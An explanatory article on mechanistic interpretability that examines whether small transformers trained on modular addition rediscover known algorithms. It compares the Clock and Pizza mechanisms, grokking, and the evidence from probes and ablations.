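# Do neural networks rediscover the known algorithms for the tasks they are trained on, and how would we tell?

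## What would it mean for a network to rediscover an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's answers match a set of examples. Some training tasks, such as adding whole numbers or combining two permutations (rearrangements of a list), have solutions that people worked out long ago. Networks trained only on examples of these tasks often reach perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, want to know how these networks do it.

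In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask whether networks trained on well-understood tasks "reliably rediscover known algorithms for solving those tasks". They conclude, from networks that add small numbers, that rediscovery is "not inevitable". Several earlier studies had suggested that networks do rediscover known algorithms. Researchers had found a procedure for detecting curves in the weights of an image classifier, and a mechanism for copying sequences in language models. Others had reported recognisable methods for arithmetic on groups (sets of objects, such as rotations, with a rule for combining any two into a third) and for in-context linear regression, where a network fits a line to examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

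An algorithm can be understandable without being already known, since people can come to understand a method that nobody had used before. Zhong and colleagues describe the algorithms found in earlier work as interpretable, but familiar only in some cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A person might add numbers by carrying digits, but a small network did it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The mathematics is old, but few people would think of using it to add whole numbers.

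### Functions and algorithms

A function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a procedure, with specified intermediate steps, for getting from one to the other. Several algorithms can compute the same function, as addition on a clock face shows. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, which mathematicians write as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12) and call modular addition. One can look up the answer in row 8, column 6 of a table with 144 entries. One can also add 8 and 6 to get 14, divide by 12 and keep the remainder, 2. A third way is to give each hour an angle of 30°, add 240° and 180° to get 420°, and subtract a full turn of 360°. The remaining 60° is the position of 2 o'clock. This use of angles is the idea behind the Clock algorithm.

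All three procedures agree on all 144 pairs, so we can't tell from a perfect score which of them produced it. Psychologists met the same problem in studying the mind. Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* explains it using a distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure and build it from the same basic operations. The last condition is too strict here, since a network and a schoolchild share no basic operations. We need a standard between the two to judge rediscovery, and it helps to separate three grades of match between a network and an algorithm.

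The weakest is a match in outputs. It should include errors as well as right answers because, as the neuroscientist David Marr observed in *Vision* (1982), different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance. A network that had stored 100 of the 144 clock sums would have no basis for answering the other 44, while one that added angles imprecisely would tend to miss by an hour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend looking for such behavioural "signatures" in edge cases and breakdowns, as well as studying a network's internals. Psychologists can also use response times, which show, for instance, whether a person searching a remembered list stops at the item or continues to the end. Response times don't help with most small networks, because these do the same amount of arithmetic for every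 input.

A match in intermediate quantities is stronger. If a network gets from 8 and 6 to 2 by adding them, dividing and keeping the remainder, the number 14 should appear somewhere inside it, and later parts of the network should use it. If it adds angles, we should find angles instead. The strongest grade is a match in steps, where the network also computes the same quantities in the same order. Two pupils who multiply 23 by 14 may both write down 92 and 230 and add them, but if one starts with the units digit and the other with the tens, they match in intermediate quantities and not in steps.

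### How much detail counts

Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine, and illustrated them with a cash register. At the level of computational theory, the register performs addition, which is the right operation because we expect buying nothing to cost nothing and the order of the goods not to affect the bill. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it applies to them, such as adding Arabic numerals from the right with carrying. The hardware level covers the wires and transistors. The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child and a cash register may use the same algorithm on very different hardware, and several algorithms can usually perform the same computation. Which algorithm is convenient depends on the representation. For example, it is easy to see whether a number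 is a power of ten in Arabic numerals, or a power of two in binary. With a trained network, the researcher picks the task and can read every weight, but nobody wrote down the level in between, where an algorithm would be.

Even for ordinary programs, people disagree about when two algorithms are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise definition can capture the idea. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual modern version takes remainders. For 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18, leaving 12, then 18 by 12, leaving 6, then 12 by 6, leaving 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions for 48 and 18. The versions differ in speed and in their steps, yet most mathematicians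 call both the Euclidean algorithm. On a simple enough machine, where repeated subtraction is the natural way to divide, the difference disappears.

Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on one's purpose. A programmer short of memory has reason to distinguish two procedures that a mathematician interested in the underlying idea would treat as one. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky places every workable notion of sameness between two extremes, treating each program as its own algorithm and treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with Blass and colleagues' 2008 paper, proposes replacing the yes-or-no relation with a measure of distance between programs.

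A claim that a network has rediscovered an algorithm is incomplete until it states the level of detail at which the two match. Suppose a network adds angles on several circles at once, each with small errors, and combines the results. This is the clock-face method if we describe it coarsely, but in finer detail the network does something no clock does. Williams and colleagues hold that no level of description is privileged and that we should judge a description by how well it helps us predict and control the network. Their view leaves open whether one network can have two correct explanations.

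### Inside a small network

Much of the evidence comes from networks like the one that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add numbers modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It first turns each input symbol into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. Attention then combines the information at different positions in the input into a weighted mixture, with weights that depend on the input. The result passes to a hidden layer of 512 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. The network uses the hidden units' outputs to compute 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the highest score.

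There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and held out the rest to test whether it had learned more than the examples it saw. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that do little to reduce the error drift towards zero.

Such a network starts with no information about numbers. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which set the pattern for this work, represents every number as a separate abstract symbol, and the network isn't given its digits. The task resembles filling in the blanks in a Sudoku grid, so two tasks that look different to us can be the same task for the network. For example, multiplying the numbers 1 to 4 modulo 5 is the same as adding 0 to 3 modulo 4 under other names. If we write 1, 2, 4 and 3 as 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, we can multiply them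 by adding their exponents. It would therefore not be strange for a network to multiply modulo a prime number by a method that people would use for addition.

Power and colleagues also discovered grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to answer held-out questions correctly only much later. They trained one network on division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach the same level and barely improved in the first 100,000. In a related task, multiplying permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to the training. On some tasks, the networks never learned to answer held-out questions. When trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised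 their training data, even when it made up 95 per cent of the table.

Grokking matters here because the network appears to switch from a lookup table to a rule, though the change is less sudden than the jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases: memorisation, formation of the general mechanism, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised part. Held-out accuracy jumped during the cleanup, when the mechanism was already in place. Some networks also learn a rule without a long delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Whether it comes early or late, high accuracy on held-out sums rules out a bare table of the training examples but doesn't identify the rule the network learned.

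To tell which algorithm a network uses, researchers have to examine its internal values, and they have three main tools for this. In probing, they fit a simple predictor to those values to see whether some quantity, such as an angle, can be read from them. Sharkey and colleagues caution that a probe detects correlations, so a quantity may be readable even if the network doesn't use it. In ablation, researchers remove part of the network and see whether performance depends on it. In a causal intervention, they change an internal value and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if a network adds hours on a 12-hour clock by adding angles, then replacing the 240° that stands for 8 with the 270° that stands for 9 should change its answer to 8 + 6 from 2 to 3.

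### From one network to many

An explanation of one network is more useful if it also holds for others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that it often does. Their universality hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a feature is a property of the input that some combination of units tracks, and a circuit is a set of connected features with the weights between them. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was mainly that curve detectors and a few other simple visual features appeared in several image classifiers. They suggested that researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of visual features if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, but would have to study a handful of important models one at a time if it were mostly false.

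Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality says that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality says that common principles exist, but that each network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings that networks learn similar representations across different datasets, training objectives, and even vision and language, perhaps because the data share structure. Of the three grades, these findings support at most a match in intermediate quantities, since two networks could place numbers on the same circle and then compute with them differently.

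Universality and rediscovery are also separate claims. Every network might converge on the same method, but one that no person had thought of. Or one network might use a textbook method while another, trained on the same data from different random initial weights, does not.

Tasks with known solutions are good for testing both claims because researchers can list candidate algorithms in advance and work out what each one predicts. The right answer is always known, and when there are only a few thousand possible inputs, researchers can check every one. Chughtai and colleagues add that a fully worked-out algorithm provides a ground truth for comparing networks, whereas other studies can only measure how similar two networks' internal numbers are.

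The same qualities make these tasks unusual. The networks are tiny and often train on a third or a half of all possible inputs, while a language model constantly has to process new sentences. Power and colleagues point out that grokking is also far more pronounced on small arithmetic tables than comparable effects are on natural data. And ordinary tasks seldom come with a formula to check against. Olah and colleagues gathered seven kinds of evidence that certain units in an image classifier detect curves, including synthetic images and a copy of the circuit with every weight set by hand, but they still could not rule out that the units occasionally respond to something else.

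## What does a network trained on modular addition compute?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the modulus-113 network described above places each number on several circles, computes where the sum of two numbers falls on each circle, and scores every possible answer by how close it lies to those positions. They called this method Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock.

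The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and researchers read its answer from its output at the equals sign. Its attention step has four heads, which run in parallel and have separate weights.

### Adding angles by multiplying coordinates

The Clock's first step is the embedding, which maps a number *a* to a point on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. For modulus *n* and frequency *k*, *w* is 360° × *k*/*n*. An ordinary clock has *n* = 12 and *k* = 1, so *w* is 30°. With angles measured clockwise from 12 o'clock, cos(*wa*) is the height of the point above the centre and sin(*wa*) is its distance to the right. The number 8 lies at 240°, so its coordinates (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)) are (−0.5, −0.87). The number 6 lies at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).

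The network holds these coordinates and not the angles, so it can't simply add 240 and 180. It can get the coordinates of the sum from two identities of school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 8 and 6, the first line gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The two angles add up to 420°, but no step has to subtract a full turn because sines and cosines repeat every 360°.

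The last step gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate, so it reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For 8 + 6, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. Since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) don't depend on the input, the network can store them as fixed weights and compute this step as a weighted sum. The middle step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, which no weighted sum can do.

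### Why the network needs several circles

On a circle with 113 positions, neighbours are 3.2° apart, and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.998. With a single circle, the right answer therefore scores less than 0.002 higher than the closest wrong answers. That is enough to identify the right answer if the arithmetic is exact, but training rewards the network for giving that answer a high probability, which requires a larger gap between the scores.

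Other frequencies place different numbers side by side. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore scores 0.998 on this circle. At frequency 35, the same answer lies almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores close to 1 on both circles, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, an answer off by 8 scores about 1.4, and one off by 16 scores about 2.6.

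The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for the right answer to score clearly above the others. By their formula, four random frequencies for modulus 113 have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of its own score. Single-frequency solutions exist, but McCracken and colleagues found that training rarely produces them.

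### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for circles in the embedding. A Fourier transform can pick out waves of 56 frequencies for the numbers 0 to 112, but only six were present in the embedding to any significant degree. The training data present the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the pattern doesn't show that the network uses these waves to add. One of the six frequencies hardly appeared in the later layers, so the researchers counted only five as key frequencies.

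They then examined the weights that connect the 512 hidden units to the 113 logits. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced these weights with an error of under 0.55 per cent. Each pattern multiplies a weighted sum of the hidden units. The Clock predicts that the sum for the cosine at frequency 14 should be a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The researchers measured 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), which is very close to the first identity above. Across the ten patterns, the predicted term explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the weighted sum. The scoring formula, with one adjustable number for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in about 1.4 million logits. This is good evidence that the hidden layer contains the position of the sum and that the final weights use it, but weaker evidence of how the network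 computes that position.

Nanda and colleagues also fitted each hidden unit with a formula made of waves at a single frequency and products of two such waves. For 433 of the 512 units, the formula explained more than 85 per cent of the variation. Units with the same frequency contributed only that frequency to the logits.

They tested whether the network depends on these quantities by replacing or removing them and measuring the loss, the error that training reduces. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

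| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten patterns | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the terms for the sum *a* + *b* in the hidden units | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten patterns | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The ablations show that the network needs the waves the Clock predicts and little else. The improvements in the middle of the table are large only in percentage terms, because the original loss was already tiny. All these changes act on the hidden layer or on what follows it, so a network that computed the same quantities in a different way would pass the same tests. Zhong and colleagues argue that some closely related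 networks do compute them differently.

### Following the Clock through training

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to look back over the training run with two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the network's visible performance stays flat. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing these five frequencies would make a network that relied on the Clock fail, but it should have little effect on a memorised table, which should be spread over all the frequencies.

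For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, as we would expect from memorisation. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although performance on both training and held-out sums hardly changed. During this period the network increasingly relied on the key frequencies, even for sums it had already memorised. Held-out loss then dropped sharply during the cleanup, between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

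This links the proposed mechanism to the network's ability to handle new sums, which a study of the finished weights alone could not do. But the measures can only be computed in hindsight, because they require knowing the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says this is typical of progress measures and that grokking is the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

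The boundary between memorising and generalising may also be less sharp than the three phases suggest. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed a network without attention as it learned to add modulo 23. They describe its memorised solution as a distorted version of the Fourier solution, in which every frequency grows within each hidden unit, but at different speeds. Weight decay later removed all but the strongest frequency in each unit.

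The final mechanism was fairly consistent across networks. Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights, and each used three or four key frequencies, though not the same ones. They report that every network they trained with weight decay used some variation of the method if it learned to generalise, including two-layer networks and networks with moduli 53 and 109. But the scoring formula fitted some networks poorly. A network trained on 80 per cent of the sums had only two key frequencies, and the formula explained just 64 per cent of the variation in its logits. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, used eight or nine frequencies, and the formula explained less than 75 per cent. These networks still answered more than 99 per cent of held-out sums correctly, so the poorer fit did not show up in their accuracy.

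*Assign and Add* (2026) reports similar hidden units in a transformer trained on a larger task that includes modular addition. The paper compares one unit in detail, and that unit's values match the theoretical pattern for frequency 11 almost perfectly.

### How ReLU units produce the products

The Clock's middle step needs products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*). Attention can compute some of them, because it multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. In the modulus-113 network, one head did this at frequency 35 and another at frequency 52. The other two heads had opposite patterns of weights that cancelled out, so together they only made the embeddings larger. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the ReLU layer. Nanda and colleagues described that layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it turned one into the other.

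Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for a related design. Their networks added modulo 59 and had uniform attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Attention therefore only averages the two embeddings, so the ReLU layer must do all the multiplication.

The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 210°, at 0.87 of the distance from the centre to the rim. Their sum is at 420°, twice that angle, so the layer has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that it does by running every possible input, but this didn't explain how.

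Yip and colleagues explained this by a relation between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A unit responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a certain direction, φ. The response shrinks with the cosine of the angle between them, and the ReLU sets it to zero beyond 90°. The unit's outgoing weights form a wave over the possible answers that peaks at the angle 2φ. If the midpoint is at 210°, units with φ at 190°, 210° and 230° all respond, and they add most to the scores of answers at 20°, 60° and 100°. The contributions on either side balance, so the total peaks at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Doubling also gives the right answer when the midpoint is on the opposite side. On the same clock, 11 + 3 is also 2, and its midpoint is at 30°, which doubles to 60°.

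If there were infinitely many units, with directions spread evenly around the circle, their total would be an integral over φ. Writing θ for half the angle of the sum, *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, we get

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(*wc* − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This follows from substituting *u* = φ − θ. The ReLU removes contributions from *u* outside the range −90° to 90°, leaving the cosine on the right multiplied by the integral of cos *u* cos 2*u* over that range, which is ⅔. The result has the same form as the Clock's score, but in this network the distance of the midpoint from the centre also scales it.

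A real layer has a limited number of units, and each acts like one rectangle in a sum that approximates the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the layer as performing numerical integration. In their main network, which had four key frequencies, the outgoing angle was almost exactly twice the incoming one. Across all inputs, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent.

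Yip and colleagues also derived a limit on this error from the weights, without running the inputs. The curve is never steeper than 2, which limits how far the area of a rectangle of a given width can be from the area under the curve. This approach follows the idea of a compact proof, which uses an explanation to guarantee a result without checking every input. Their limits were between 48 and 70 per cent of the size of the integral. A limit below 100 per cent means the explanation carries real information about the layer, but these limits are more than ten times the actual errors. They attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles that partly cancel, which they could not account for efficiently.

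Of 151 networks trained from different starting weights, 100 had matching incoming and outgoing frequencies in every relevant unit. In those 100 networks, the integration errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

A good fit to a network's logits, such as the 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported, doesn't establish the steps that produced them. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the plain Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the logits, while the formula that includes the distance of the midpoint from the centre explained 86 per cent. Yet this network averages its inputs before the ReLU layer, and its attention can't multiply them. The Clock formula fitted better because most units in their networks also carried a smaller wave at twice their main frequency. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the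 centre and gives only a weak signal, and the smaller wave raised the score of the right answer in just these cases.

The ReLU can multiply because it contains an absolute value: ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 term is linear, so it can't create products. The |*x*|/2 term has a V-shaped graph, roughly like that of *x*², and squaring a sum of two waves does create a product: (cos *wa* + cos *wb*)² contains the term 2 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*). He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |*x*|, *x*² or *x*⁴, but fell to about 4 per cent with *x* or *x*³, which have no symmetric part. Guessing among the 23 possible answers would give the same accuracy.

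The units' directions can also be random. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with wave-shaped weights and random directions gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows, provided each unit's outgoing direction is the sum of its two incoming ones.

This way of multiplying produces extra peaks in the network's scores that the Clock would not. He and colleagues analysed an idealised network that squares its inputs and uses every frequency. Its scores have a main peak at the right answer and two peaks about half as high, at twice each input. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the main peak is at 14 and the smaller ones are at 16 and 12.

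The ReLU layer probably also does much of the multiplying in networks with learnable attention, such as the one Nanda and colleagues studied. McCracken and colleagues found that, in both designs, most hidden units before the ReLU contained little more than one wave in *a* added to one wave in *b*, with no products yet.

### Was this a known algorithm?

Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm familiar to anyone who has learned to read a clock. That is fair at a coarse level, but a person would read off the final angle. The network compares the sum with all 113 candidates and adds up the results from several circles, including one where 0 sits next to 8.

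The trigonometry is old, but nobody teaches addition this way because someone who can add 240 and 180 degrees can already add 8 and 6, and multiplying cosines would only make the job longer. The network, however, receives symbols with no numerical value. Its layers already compute weighted sums, and waves repeat, so it needs no separate step for the wrap-around. Its intermediate quantities match the textbook identities more closely than its steps do. Researchers have found the sine and cosine of the sum where the Clock algorithm would place them, but the ReLU layer produces them with many overlapping approximations instead of the four multiplications in the identities.

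McCracken and colleagues think the computation resembles a different piece of textbook mathematics, the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that any whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding the two remainders separately and combining the results. Each circle in a network acts like one remainder, except that it narrows the answer down to a group of nearby positions rather than an exact class. McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. Instead, networks often learned only one frequency that fitted a factor, alongside others that did not, and the hidden units for both kinds behaved in much the same way.

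## Does the same sum lead different networks to different algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that the two used different algorithms. The networks differed only in their attention, which was learnable in one, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and uniform in the other. Both placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. The learnable-attention network seemed to use the Clock, and the uniform-attention network seemed to use a method that nobody had described before, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza.

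McCracken and colleagues replied that both networks follow a single template. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further, arguing that the Clock does not arise in practice.

### Adding by finding a midpoint

The Pizza begins with points on a circle, as the Clock does, but averages them instead of multiplying their coordinates. If *w* is again the angle between consecutive numbers, the midpoint of *a* and *b* is

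½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*), sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The last bracket is a point on the rim at half the angle of the sum. The size of the factor in front of it is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

On a clock face, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and so do 11 and 3. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 11 and 3 lies towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the straight line between 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which give the Pizza algorithm its name.

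To read off the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues derived a way to do this with absolute values, which ReLU units can easily produce. It relies on the approximation

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| is approximately the cosine of the sum's angle times the midpoint's distance from the centre. Turning the axes by 45° gives the corresponding approximation for the sine, (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. For 8 and 6, these are 0.32 and 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at 63°, and the nearest hour is 2 o'clock, at 60°.

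The last step compares this point with every candidate *c*, as in the Clock, and gives it the score

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the right answer to 8 + 6 scores about 0.87 instead of 1.

Trained networks use more than four absolute values. Zhong and colleagues analysed a related network that has no attention, adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two hidden layers. For one of its circles, 44 units in the first hidden layer each responded to a different weighted sum of *x* and *y*, and their combined output closely followed a wave at twice the midpoint's angle. Removing the ReLU from the second hidden layer left accuracy at 100 per cent, so the first layer alone doubled the angle.

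The method breaks down when two numbers lie opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7, for example, is the centre, where every answer scores zero. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also at the centre, although the three sums are 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the extra factor can still fall to 0.027.

Several circles together solve most of this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the uniform-attention network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*. For its three main circles together, they report 91.4 per cent accuracy in one part of the paper and 99.7 per cent in another.

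The network also had three additional circles, each with twice the frequency of a main circle. Numbers that are opposite each other on a main circle coincide on the corresponding additional circle. For example, 1 and 7 are at 30° and 210°, and doubling these angles gives 60° and 420°, which are the same direction. The opposite direction is 240°, or 8 o'clock, which is the right answer to 1 + 7. The smaller wave that Yip and colleagues found at twice the main frequency appears to be the same correction. The additional circles mattered more early in training. After 600 passes through the data, removing one of them cut a network's accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent, but in the finished network removing all three lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

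### How the two networks differ

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One, *gradient symmetricity*, is the average cosine of the angle between the gradients of a score with respect to the embeddings of *a* and *b*. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the score fastest. A network that uses only the midpoint responds in the same way to a change in either number, so its gradient symmetricity would be 100 per cent. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The Clock's formula implies that the angle between the two gradients equals the angle between the two numbers on the circle, so the average cosine over all pairs is zero.

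*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the right answer depends on *a* − *b*, the difference between the inputs. The score depends on this difference in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of the score among sums with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided it by the standard deviation among all sums. A value of 0 means that the difference accounts for all the variation in the score, and a value near 1 means that it accounts for almost none.

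| | Exact Pizza | Uniform attention | Learnable attention | Exact Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | Undefined |

The last entry is undefined because an exact Clock gives every right answer the same score, leaving no variation to divide up. The learnable-attention network's 0.85 therefore describes the pattern of its deviations from an exact Clock. Its gradient value is also a third of the way from the Clock's to the Pizza's.

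The gradient symmetricity of 99.37 per cent is less informative than it looks, because uniform attention adds the two embeddings together before the ReLU layer, which makes the gradients nearly symmetric whatever that layer does. They are not perfectly symmetric because a connection carries the second number's embedding past the attention step. Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of the Pizza and use gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock.

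They also compared the formulas with all 205,379 scores of the uniform-attention network, one circle at a time. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The two formulas overlap, so the Clock's 75 per cent doesn't mean that the network is partly a Clock. When Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial scores that followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula still explained 81 per cent of their variation. The Pizza formula did equally well on artificial Clock scores. The evidence for the Pizza is therefore that its formula fits almost perfectly, and much better than the Clock formula.

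The learnable-attention network also differed when Zhong and colleagues removed circles from it. With one circle left, its accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*, and with three it was 100 per cent. We would expect this from the Clock, which handles opposite numbers correctly.

### From one design to the other

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended the two designs. An *attention rate* sets the weighting, from 0 for fully uniform attention to 1 for fully learnable attention. They trained many networks with random rates and kept those with circular embeddings and perfect accuracy on held-out sums. By both measures, networks with low rates used the Pizza and networks with high rates used the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them.

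The change came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, which have longer embeddings and more hidden units. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but improves attention less, since its weights remain single numbers. They tested this by training networks eight times the usual width with fully learnable attention. After several tries, they got one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. In another learnable-attention network, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early in training and gradually disappeared. The design therefore makes one result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Zhong and colleagues think some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

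Networks without attention gave more puzzling results. Some added the two embeddings and passed the total to one hidden layer, while others passed it to two. Those with two layers looked more like the Pizza, although both kinds received only the total. A third kind received the two embeddings side by side, or *concatenated*, and had very high distance irrelevance. Sager and colleagues compared many training methods for networks that added modulo 31, also with concatenated inputs, and concluded that none of the networks used the Pizza because distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in all of them.

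### Networks without circles

The division in these experiments covers only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular if its four largest principal components, the directions in which it varies most, were almost pure waves. Of the one-layer transformers with perfect held-out accuracy, 34.31 per cent had circular embeddings. For transformers with two, three and four layers, the figures were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or on looping curves in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work.

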